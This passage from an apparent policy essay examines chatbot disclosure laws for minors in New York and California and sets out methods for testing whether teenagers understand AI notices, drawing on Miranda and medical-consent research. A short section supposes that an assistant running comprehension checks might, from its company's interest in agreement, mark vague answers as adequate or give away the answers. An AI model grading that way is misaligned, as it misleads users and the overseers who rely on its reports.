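Adam's Law has the strongest wording of the American statutes, but "reasonably calculated" describes how carefully the company designed the notice, not whether it worked. By the start of 2028 and every two years after that, companies must test their products with children and parents to ensure that people can find and use the safety features, but the law doesn't require them to test whether a child understands the notices. A child who didn't understand a bad notice can sue only if it caused actual harm, and emotional harm has to amount to serious distress.

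The UK's Children's Code comes closest to requiring evidence that minors understand what they are told. Under the Code, companies should either test their privacy information on users of the relevant age and record the results, or record why they decided not to.

### Changing the product so that there is less to explain

The New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) bans 12 kinds of "unsafe" feature for users under 18 but doesn't require any notice. The banned features include replies which suggest that the companion is human, is alive or feels human emotions. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the law on 28 October, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers nearly any generative AI system that holds an ongoing conversation, not just companion apps, with exceptions for narrow uses such as customer service.

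New York's test for deception is unusually protective. Replies mustn't have a tendency to deceive minors, including "credulous and unthinking minors", so a company couldn't defend a misleading reply by arguing that a sensible 15-year-old would have seen through it. European law usually uses the standard of a reasonably well-informed and careful person, though the Commission expects less of that person when children are in the audience.

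The law also prohibits some practices that a notice would otherwise have to explain. A chatbot can't use what a minor said about her health, well-being or personal life in an earlier session, or more than 12 hours before. If Hanna lived in New York, ChatGPT couldn't bring up her parents' arguments the next week, so she wouldn't need a warning that it might. Adam's Law requires memory between conversations to be off by default, with somewhat different rules for those aged 16 and over. It also limits the use of children's data to purposes such as providing the service, keeping users safe and obeying the law, which seems to rule out using their chats to train models for other products.

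These bans suit matters that a teenager can't judge for herself, but they can also hinder honest conversation. New York's ban covers fictional characters, so a suspect in Joel's detective story apparently couldn't claim to be human even though Joel wrote the scene. The law also bars companies from misleading minors about AI's "non-sentient nature", which it treats as a fact. An assistant could accurately tell a 16-year-old that experts disagree about machine consciousness, but a cautious company might block that answer. California's rule is better here because it requires measures only against chatbots *claiming* to be conscious or capable of emotion, so they can still describe the debate.

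Both states' laws depend on knowing who is a minor. In New York, a company can't take a user's word that she is an adult. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) explains that in California, a company must either determine each user's age or protect everyone as if they were children. Protecting everyone would avoid the age checks and let a company write one plain set of notices, but adults would face the time limits until the company knew they weren't children.

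### Whether the law should prescribe the words

Lawmakers could go further and write the notice themselves, as they do for cigarette packets. The best argument for this is that companies have a reason to soften bad news, with phrases such as "Improve the model for everyone" that a regulator would not write. Fixed wording also makes compliance easy to check and saves a small company the cost of hiring a lawyer. It lets teenagers recognise the same message in every app, which is partly why the Commission recommends standard labels. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 chatbot bills in American states this year, so a company might also welcome one sentence that every state accepted.

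When a law prescribes the wording of a warning, every company has to display it even if it is uninformative, as with the warning about "some minors" in SB 243. The wording can also become outdated, because legislatures are slow and the facts about a product can change in a week. A required statement that "your chats are used for training" would be false for Microsoft's teenage users and true for many of OpenAI's. A company that has displayed the required words may also see no need to find out whether anyone understood them.

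Disclosure laws in the United States also face a constitutional difficulty. Since *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about lawyers' advertising, courts have been more willing to let the government require businesses to make statements that are purely factual and uncontroversial. "You are talking to an AI" should pass that test, but "This AI has no feelings" might not, because informed people dispute it.

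It makes sense for the law to prescribe wording only for facts that are the same in every product, most obviously that the user is talking to an AI. For data and limits, the law can list the facts a notice must contain and when it must appear, and let the company write the sentences. Regulators could still publish model wording, as American financial regulators did for banks in 2009 with a privacy form developed by testing drafts on consumers. Banks don't have to use the form, but those that use it properly can rely on it to meet the rules on what a privacy notice must contain. A form for chatbots would need versions for the common combinations of settings, and the regulator would need to withdraw any sentence as soon as it stopped being true.

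## Testing whether an explanation was understood

Regulators that publish template wording for chatbots, and companies that write their own, have to find out whether teenagers understand it. They can ask teenagers what a notice means or watch what teenagers do after reading it. Both methods require care, because an easy enough question can make almost any notice look clear.

### Ticks, timers and "I understand"

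Companies can collect some evidence of understanding at no cost by recording whether a user ticked the box, how long the page stayed open, and whether she tapped a button marked "I understand".

A trial in Geneva is a good reason to distrust all three. In *Comparison of Audiovisual and Paper-Based Materials for 1-Time Informed Consent for Research*, Baggio, Gétaz and colleagues (2022) asked 100 adolescents in a detention centre to let researchers reuse their medical data, which is fairly close to what a chatbot company asks. They randomly assigned 51 to a paper explanation and 49 to a four-minute video with the same legal information. In the paper group, 69% signed, compared with 90% in the video group. But the two groups understood about equally well, averaging 6.0 and 6.3 correct answers to eight true-or-false questions. A company that judged understanding by counting signatures would have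 wrongly concluded that the video explained things much better.

The format of an explanation can raise or lower agreement. *Electronic informed consent*, a review of digital consent methods, describes one trial in which a video raised people's willingness to take part in research from 35% to 62%, and another in which parents who saw a video were less likely to enrol.

Reading time is no better a measure of understanding. The Geneva readers took seven minutes on average, nearly twice the length of the video, and understood no more than the viewers did. Someone who keeps a page open for seven minutes may be reading carefully, may be confused or may have put the phone down.

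Tapping "I understand" is a sign of confidence, but a confused reader may also feel confident. The Geneva adolescents rated the explanation 4.8 out of 6 for being easy to understand, but only 22% answered all eight questions correctly. *Improving assent in health research* (Soll, Guraiib and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 19 studies of 2,805 young people, and in two of those studies the children overestimated how much they had understood.

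### Recognition questions and missing words

In a recognition question, the reader picks the right answer from a list or judges a statement true or false. Software can score thousands of answers at once, but readers can guess, especially when the wrong options are implausible. A simple precaution is to give the questions to teenagers who haven't seen the notice. If most of them answer a question correctly, it doesn't measure what readers learned from the notice.

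Teenagers can also recognize a correct answer without understanding it well. *Then and Now* (Riggs Romaine, 2008) describes pupils who had lessons on the rights they have when police question them. Afterwards they could answer true-or-false questions about those rights, but they still didn't adequately understand the key words or what the right to silence was for.

A cloze test removes words from a text and asks readers to fill them in, as the Navy's researchers did when they built the Flesch-Kincaid formula. But a teenager can complete "People may ___ some of your chats" from grammar and common sense without realising that the sentence applies to her own chats. If she writes "see" and the scorer accepts only "read", she loses a mark for a good answer. The method suits a long policy better than a short notice, because a 40-word notice with every fifth word missing has only eight gaps, and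 some of those will replace words like "the".

### How young suspects explain their rights

Asking people to put a statement into their own words makes guessing much harder. The most thorough use of this method with teenagers concerns the Miranda warning, which American police must give suspects in custody before questioning them. Like a sign-up screen, the warning comes just before a young person gives something up. It tells suspects that they may stay silent, that what they say can be used in court, that they may have a lawyer before and during questioning, and that the lawyer is free if they can't afford one.

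Grisso (1979), in *Competence of Juveniles to Waive Rights*, tested 431 people aged 10 to 16, most of them in a juvenile detention centre near St. Louis. An interviewer read out each part of the Miranda warning and asked what it meant. Adequate explanations scored two points, doubtful ones one, and wrong ones zero. Only about 20% explained all four parts adequately, and about 55% got at least one part completely wrong.

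Riggs Romaine compared these results with those of 109 offenders aged 16 and under, whom researchers tested more than 20 years later with updated wording.

| Part of the warning | 1970s: adequate | 1970s: wrong | 2000s: adequate | 2000s: wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You may stay silent | 89% | 9% | 46% | 27% |
| What you say can be used in court | 63% | 24% | 59% | 14% |
| You may have a lawyer before and during questioning | 30% | 45% | 42% | 13% |
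| The lawyer is free if you can't pay | 85% | 5% | 72% | 12% |

By the 2000s, television had made the warning famous, but young people tested then averaged 5.5 out of 8, no better than the 5.9 average in the 1970s. The comparison is rough because the later group had lower verbal IQ scores and heard different wording. Still, hearing a notice repeatedly doesn't seem to teach people what it means. In the 1970s study, young people with more arrests did no better overall than those with fewer.

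The wrong answers are more useful to a writer than the scores. Some of Grisso's participants thought they *had* to remain silent. Others took "anything you say" to mean swearing or lying. In a separate vocabulary test, 59% couldn't explain "interrogation". The word "training" could easily cause the same problem in a chatbot notice. If several teenagers explained "People may read some of your chats" as "other users can see them", the writer would know to replace "people" with "people who work for the company".

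Understanding varied with both age and intelligence. Under-15s generally fell short of the standard that a panel of lawyers and judges considered adequate, as did 15- and 16-year-olds with IQs below 80. Those aged 15 and 16 with average intelligence did about as well as 17- to 22-year-olds of similar intelligence. But between a third and a half of this group didn't show adequate understanding, so a notice may be bad even if teenagers understand it as well as adults do.

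Grisso's team interviewed the young people in fairly good conditions. They waited until the young people had been in detention for at least a day, and told them that the interview wouldn't affect their cases. Testing a chatbot notice in a quiet room would also overstate how well teenagers understand it in everyday use.

Simplifying Miranda warnings hasn't reliably helped young people understand them. In *Juveniles' Miranda comprehension*, Messenheimer gave two versions to 16 young offenders, who understood two of the warnings better in the version with the higher reading level. The sample was tiny, though, and *Measuring Youth's Knowledge, Comprehension, and Appreciation of Miranda Warnings* concludes that complex language matters. How police deliver the warning may matter too. In *An Examination of Juveniles' Miranda Abilities*, Steadham, Carter and colleagues found that easy-to-read written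 warnings did slightly better than the same kind of warning both read and heard.

Paraphrasing also has weaknesses. Scorers need training, although pairs of scorers agreed closely on Grisso's test, with correlations of 0.92 or more. A person can also rearrange the words without understanding much. In the 1970s, 85% of participants adequately explained the right to a free lawyer, but among the 105 who also took a true-or-false test, only 40% correctly judged all three rewordings of that right. Recognition questions can therefore be harder than paraphrasing if their false statements are plausible enough.

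As with the MacCAT interviews, a paraphrasing test can underestimate how much people understand if they struggle to express themselves. *Oral language skills and mental health in female prisoners* cites a study in which 75% of a group with language disorder didn't understand the Miranda warning, compared with 30% of a control group. Much of that gap is probably real misunderstanding, but a tester should still let people speak instead of typing, and ask a follow-up question before marking an answer wrong.

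### Teach-back and new situations

Teach-back adds correction to paraphrasing. The tester asks people to explain what they were told, corrects any mistakes and asks again, so it teaches as well as tests. British police do something similar with the caution, their version of the warning. *Confession to Make*, a study of British and American police interviews, found that the British officers always asked suspects to explain each of the caution's three parts, while the American cases it examined were very different.

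A teenager who is corrected and then asked the same question again may only repeat the correction. Suppose Joel says that only software reads his chats, and the tester replies that some people at the company may read them too. Joel can now repeat that sentence whether or not he understood it. A different question would be a better test, such as "Your friend says nobody can ever see what she types. Is she right?"

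A new-situation question asks people to apply a fact to a case the notice didn't mention. Grisso asked such questions using pictures and short stories about suspects, police and lawyers. *Juveniles' Miranda comprehension* (2015), a study of 183 young people in the justice system, found that they had more difficulty with appreciation than with understanding. A test that only asks people to paraphrase a notice will therefore tend to make the notice look more successful than it is.

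People may also understand the rules they must follow better than what the other side is allowed to do. In *Measuring Youth's Knowledge, Comprehension, and Appreciation of Miranda Warnings*, 79% of the young participants knew the consequence of lying to the police in an interrogation, but only 12% knew that police may legally lie to them. Teenagers who know what they aren't allowed to type into a chatbot may know just as little about what the company can do with what they do type.

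A teenager can get a new-situation question wrong simply because she misread the story. She might also answer correctly about an imaginary friend without thinking of her own chats, so at least one question should be about her.

### Waiting a week, and watching what people do

Consent to an assistant can last for years, so it matters what people remember. Soll and colleagues cite a study of young cancer patients in which about half had forgotten within a few months of joining that their treatment counted as research.

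The results were better in an asthma trial. *Comprehension by Caregivers and Adolescents of Clinical Trial Information* (Blake, Antal and colleagues, 2023) tested 12- to 17-year-olds with 17 open questions at the start and again after 20 weeks, and their scores hardly changed. But these teenagers were taking the medicine and reporting their symptoms throughout, which must have reminded them what the trial was about. Joel gets no such reminders about human reviewers. A test a week after sign-up would measure what he still knows when he confides in the chatbot, but a wrong answer wouldn't prove that he misunderstood on the first day, since he may have forgotten.

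The asthma study also shows why it matters how a test is scored. Blake and colleagues describe comprehension of about 83% as acceptable, but a wrong answer earned one point and a right answer three, so someone who got everything wrong would have scored 33%. If wrong answers earned nothing, the adolescents' averages would be about 74% after a conversation and 71% after a video.

Watching people act avoids some of these problems. A tester can give a teenager a practice account, ask her to turn off training, and see whether she finds the switch. Choices made in ordinary use are weaker evidence because, as with Hanna's untouched training setting, the choice alone doesn't show what the user knew.

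*Developmental Differences in Children's Learning and Use of Forensic Ground Rules* examined whether children aged 4 to 12 understood the rules for interviewing child witnesses, and whether they used them during the interview and when later asked suggestive questions. A company could similarly explain to teenagers that a chatbot's health answers may be wrong, then give them a made-up medicine problem a few days later and see who checks the chatbot's answer.

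### What raised understanding in consent trials

Trials of medical consent give some idea of which improvements are worth testing. *Improving understanding in the research informed consent process* (Nishimura, Carey and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 54 attempts to improve participants' understanding, mostly with adults. The table shows its counts beside results for young people from Soll's review.

| Change | Attempts with a significant gain | Results with young people |
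|---|---|---|
| Extra conversation | 3 of 6 | Talking to teenagers apart from their parents helped those over 15 understand risks and benefits, but not younger ones |
| Better documents | 9 of 22 | Correct answers rose from 60% to 69% in one trial and from 72% to 81% in another |
| Video and other multimedia | 5 of 16 | Correct answers rose from 49% to 65% in one trial and from 44% to 51% in another, with no significant gain in a third |
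| Questions with feedback | 1 of 3 | Correct answers rose from 63% to 93%, but fewer people finished |

Conversation has the best record of improving understanding, though very few trials have tested it. In the most impressive trial, a phone call from a nurse raised cancer patients' scores from 66% to 83%. The average benefit is unclear because Nishimura and colleagues give it as 0.53 standard deviations in their summary and 1.03 in their results. Either would be worthwhile, but a chatbot company can't have someone phone every new user.

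Better documents had a larger average effect, at 1.73 standard deviations, but most of it came from tests in which people imagined deciding whether to join a study. When people were deciding about real studies, the effect was 0.57 and could have been due to chance. Perhaps people read more carefully when reading is the whole task. A company should therefore test a notice during a real sign-up, when teenagers have other things to do, such as homework.

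In a trial with 16- to 19-year-olds, adding a sheet that stated and then corrected common mistakes about an HIV vaccine study improved understanding of two of the topics it covered. A chatbot notice could easily do the same in two sentences: "You might think only software reads your chats. Some people who work for us may read them too."

The evidence for video is weaker than its popularity suggests. The programme that raised scores from 49% to 65% included exercises that corrected children's mistakes, and those exercises may explain the gain. In the asthma study, Blake and colleagues couldn't show that a video with built-in quizzes was as good for adolescents as a conversation. *Helping Them Decide* (Weisleder, 2020), a scoping review of ways to help minors understand assent, recommends a comic book for children as young as 7. But the evidence for it is that 20 children rated its clarity,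 mostly as "excellent" or "very good", and such ratings are little better at showing understanding than a tap on "I understand". Another comic, in Soll's review, was tested with questions, and 101 children answered 83% of them correctly, but it wasn't compared with any other format.

Weisleder also reports that minors who heard about a trial without their parents present asked more questions and remembered more. Soll, describing the same experiment, says only those over 15 benefited. Even so, the finding is relevant to a chatbot company that plans to explain everything to parents and teenagers together.

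The quiz result comes from an online study of 568 gay and bisexual boys aged 14 to 17. Some had to answer two questions correctly before they could take part, and others seven. Two questions worked as well as seven, which suggests that a short quiz could be enough for a sign-up screen. However, the final test reused the same questions, so the boys may have learned the answers without understanding the explanation. Some of the boys who understood least may also have given up, which would make the remaining group look better informed.

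### Five questions about a chatbot notice

Suppose Joel's company wants to test this notice:

> A computer program writes the replies, not a person. It can be wrong, so check anything about health or safety with someone qualified. People who work for us may read some chats. We also use chats to train our AI. You can turn off training in Settings and still use the chatbot.

Five questions would cover the essentials, with four options each.

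| What it tests | Question | Right answer | Wrong options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The chatbot writes, "That sounds like a horrible day." Who wrote that? | A computer program | Someone at the company; another user; a person, if the chat is serious |
| Data | Who might read what you type? | Some people who work for the company | Nobody; only the program; anyone with an account |
| Limits | It says two medicines are safe together. What should you do before taking them? | Ask a pharmacist or doctor | Ask it if it's sure; check that it sounds confident; nothing, because it would have warned you |
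| Appreciation | Think of something you'd hate a stranger to read, but don't tell us what it is. What could happen if you typed it here? | Someone at the company could read it | Nothing, because it's personal; only the program would see it; the company would delete it |
| How to refuse | You don't want your chats used for training. How can you stop that and keep using the chatbot? | Turn off training in Settings | Type "don't train on this"; delete each chat after a week; you can't |

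The second and fourth questions have nearly the same answer on purpose. A teenager who gets the second right and the fourth wrong knows that the company's staff may read chats but doesn't think this applies to her secrets.

The wrong answers in a multiple-choice test should come from mistakes that teenagers actually make, so the company should first ask about 20 teenagers to explain the notice in their own words. It should also hide the notice before the questions appear and shuffle the answer options.

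Typing "don't train on this" into a chatbot is a sensible way to try to opt out. *… give me a lawyer, dawg* takes its title from a 22-year-old suspect who said almost those words to the police. Louisiana's Supreme Court ruled that he hadn't clearly asked for a lawyer. A chatbot company should be more generous when a teenager refuses in her own words. Its product should either act on the refusal or immediately show her the setting that turns off training.

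### Guessing, and getting all five right

If 70% of teenagers choose the right answer from four options, fewer than 70% know it. Suppose that a share *k* know the answer and everybody else guesses, with a one-in-four chance of being right:

0.70 = *k* + 0.25 × (1 − *k*), so *k* = (0.70 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75 = 0.60

If 70% of teenagers answer a four-option question correctly, about 60% know the answer, because a quarter of those who guess will be right. This assumes that all the wrong options are equally tempting. If two are so silly that everyone rules them out, guessers are right half the time and only 40% know the answer. Guessers are also right half the time on true-or-false questions. The Geneva adolescents' average of 6.2 out of 8 is 78%, but only 55% after correcting for guessing.

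A company that reports only the average score may also overstate how many teenagers understood the whole notice. Suppose 80% of teenagers get each of the five questions right. If the answers are independent, meaning that a teenager who gets one right is no more likely to get the others right, only 0.8⁵, or 33%, would get all five right. The other two-thirds would be missing at least one essential fact.

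The answers won't be independent, because careful readers tend to get several right. Multiplying the Geneva results for the eight questions predicts that 11% would get them all right, but 22% did. The company therefore has to count how many people get everything right. A group with a lower average score can also have a higher share of perfect scores. In one study in Soll's review, children who read an illustrated booklet averaged 72%, while those who read a standard form averaged 79%. Yet 35% of the booklet readers had perfect scores, compared with 22% of the form readers. The two documents described different medical studies, so this doesn't show which format was better.

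### A randomised comparison of two notices

To test whether a new notice is better than the old one, the company should show each to a random half of a group of teenagers. *Improved participants' understanding in a healthy volunteer study* (Koonrungsesomboon, Teekachunhatean and colleagues, 2015) compared two consent forms this way with 550 adult volunteers.

The number of people needed depends on how small an improvement the company wants to detect. Suppose 50% of users get all five questions right with the old notice, and the company hopes for 60% with the new one. The usual formula for the number in each group is:

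7.85 × [0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4] ÷ (0.6 − 0.5)² = 385

The multiplier of 7.85 gives an 80% chance of detecting an improvement of that size, and a 5% risk of finding a difference when the notices are equally good. The company would need 770 teenagers who finish, or about 860 at the start if one in ten drops out. Detecting a bigger improvement takes far fewer people. Baggio's team calculated that 95 people in each group were enough to detect a rise from 50% to 70%, though their calculation was about signatures, not understanding.

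These numbers are for teenagers as a whole. If the company wants to know whether the notice works for 13-year-olds, it needs about 385 of them in each group. It should also include weak readers and people still learning the language. In Geneva, adolescents who didn't speak French got about one fewer question right than those who did, even though they could have the explanation in their own language.

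The company should set a pass mark before it sees any results, because users may understand one notice better than another and still not understand it well. A reasonable mark would be that 80% of users get all five questions right. That is demanding, because about 96% would have to get each question right if the answers were independent. Adults in medical research often do far worse, and Nishimura and colleagues cite a review in which only 44% understood that they could withdraw. But those adults faced long forms about complicated trials, and this notice has about 50 words.

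With 385 readers, a result of exactly 80% could easily be luck. The company would need about 84% to be reasonably confident that the true figure is at least 80%. If the new notice gets 60% and the old one 50%, the company should use the new one for now and keep rewriting it.

The results should include everyone who saw a notice, even those who gave up. Otherwise, a notice could score well by driving away confused readers.

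### Assistants that run teach-back

An assistant could do what the nurse did on the phone, at any hour and for every user. It could ask Joel who might read his chats, notice that he has left out the reviewers, explain again and ask a different question. Today's models can easily hold that conversation, but it is less certain that they would mark the answers fairly or that the conversation would help.

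The closest evidence in Nishimura's review is a 2009 study in which Bickmore and colleagues had a computer character explain a consent form to healthy volunteers. Those volunteers scored 42%, compared with 39% for those who had a human explainer, in a comparison of only 18 people. People scored higher with either explainer than by reading alone, but only if they already had adequate health literacy. If the same pattern holds for chatbots, automated teach-back would help teenagers with lower literacy the least, even though they need it most.

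The assistant also has a conflict of interest, because the company it works for wants Joel to agree. It might accept "they can see stuff" as good enough, or give so many hints that Joel can't fail. A fixed marking guide, like the one used in Grisso's interviews, would help. For the question about who may read chats, "someone who works there could look at it" would score two points. "They can see it" would score one, and the assistant would ask who "they" are. "Just the AI" would score zero.

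Before relying on the assistant's marks, the company should have two people score several hundred real answers without seeing those marks, and check that the assistant agrees with them about as closely as they agree with each other. It should look at false passes separately, because a teenager who is wrongly passed may go on to confide in a product she has misunderstood, while one who is wrongly failed only loses a minute.

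The company should keep only the result of the check and shouldn't train its models on what the user typed. Two or three questions are probably enough. If the check is too long, a teenager who wants help with algebra will go elsewhere or ask another chatbot for the answers to the check.

### Language models in place of teenage readers

An even cheaper test would be to ask a language model, instead of teenagers, whether a notice is clear. Mori, Ito and colleagues tested this idea in *Evaluating LLMs Towards Automated Assessment of Privacy Policy Understandability*, using five versions of a Japanese privacy policy for an imaginary step-counting app. Four contained deliberate faults, such as double negatives, technical terms and information scattered across sections. The researchers had 449 people and three models from 2024 answer questions about the policies.

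The models got 85.2% right, compared with 63.0% for the people. The models scored 100% on the version where the only difficulty was bad writing, with double negatives and a muddled order. They also correctly interpreted technical terms that many people didn't know, such as the name of a security standard. A check by a model would therefore have passed some of the sentences that confused readers most.

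When the models did fail, people usually failed too, for instance where the policy listed the data and the purposes without showing which went with which. So a wrong answer from a model is a useful warning that something is missing or badly scattered, but a right answer is no evidence that a 13-year-old would understand. Newer models are better at reading and will probably produce fewer of these warnings, so the method may get worse as models improve.

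To make a model answer like a 13-year-old who reads poorly, a company would need to know which mistakes such a reader makes, and it can only learn that from 13-year-olds. The models in Mori's study also gave nearly the same answer every time, while a class of teenagers would misread one sentence in several ways. Models are good for catching faults in an early draft, before the company takes up teenagers' time with it.

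### After a wrong answer

When a user gets a question wrong, the assistant should explain again in different words, since repeating the same sentence wouldn't help someone who has misunderstood one of its words. In one of the feedback trials, older adults who repeated a quiz after mistakes scored 89%, compared with 69% for those who didn't, though some of the difference may have come from practice with the quiz. If many users fail the same question, the company should rewrite the notice.

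Some teenagers will still get it wrong the second time. The company can then restrict the default settings so that less depends on their understanding. If Joel still thinks that nobody can read his chats, the company could turn off memory and training on his chats, and stop staff from opening them except for safety or legal reasons. He could still use the chatbot for homework, and the company could offer him the choice again in a month. Restricting the defaults is usually the best response, but no setting makes a wrong answer about medicine safe, so a user who fails that question should get a reminder whenever he asks about a dose.

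Involving a parent may protect a teenager less than expected. American courts and police forces have often relied on parents to protect young suspects, but Riggs Romaine cites research in which 66% of parents said nothing to their child when they could discuss the warning together, and about 70% gave no advice on whether to give up the rights. The company would have to test the parent's understanding too. It should also tell the teenager before contacting anyone, and must not pass on what he typed. Joel may have good reasons for not wanting his parents to ask why he uses the chatbot.

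Refusing access should be the last resort. It would mostly exclude teenagers who read poorly, have a language disorder or are new to the language, and some of them would move to an app that doesn't ask questions. But it can be right to refuse a single feature. If an assistant can send messages from a user's account, and after two explanations she still thinks it only writes drafts, the company should keep that feature switched off and let her use the rest.
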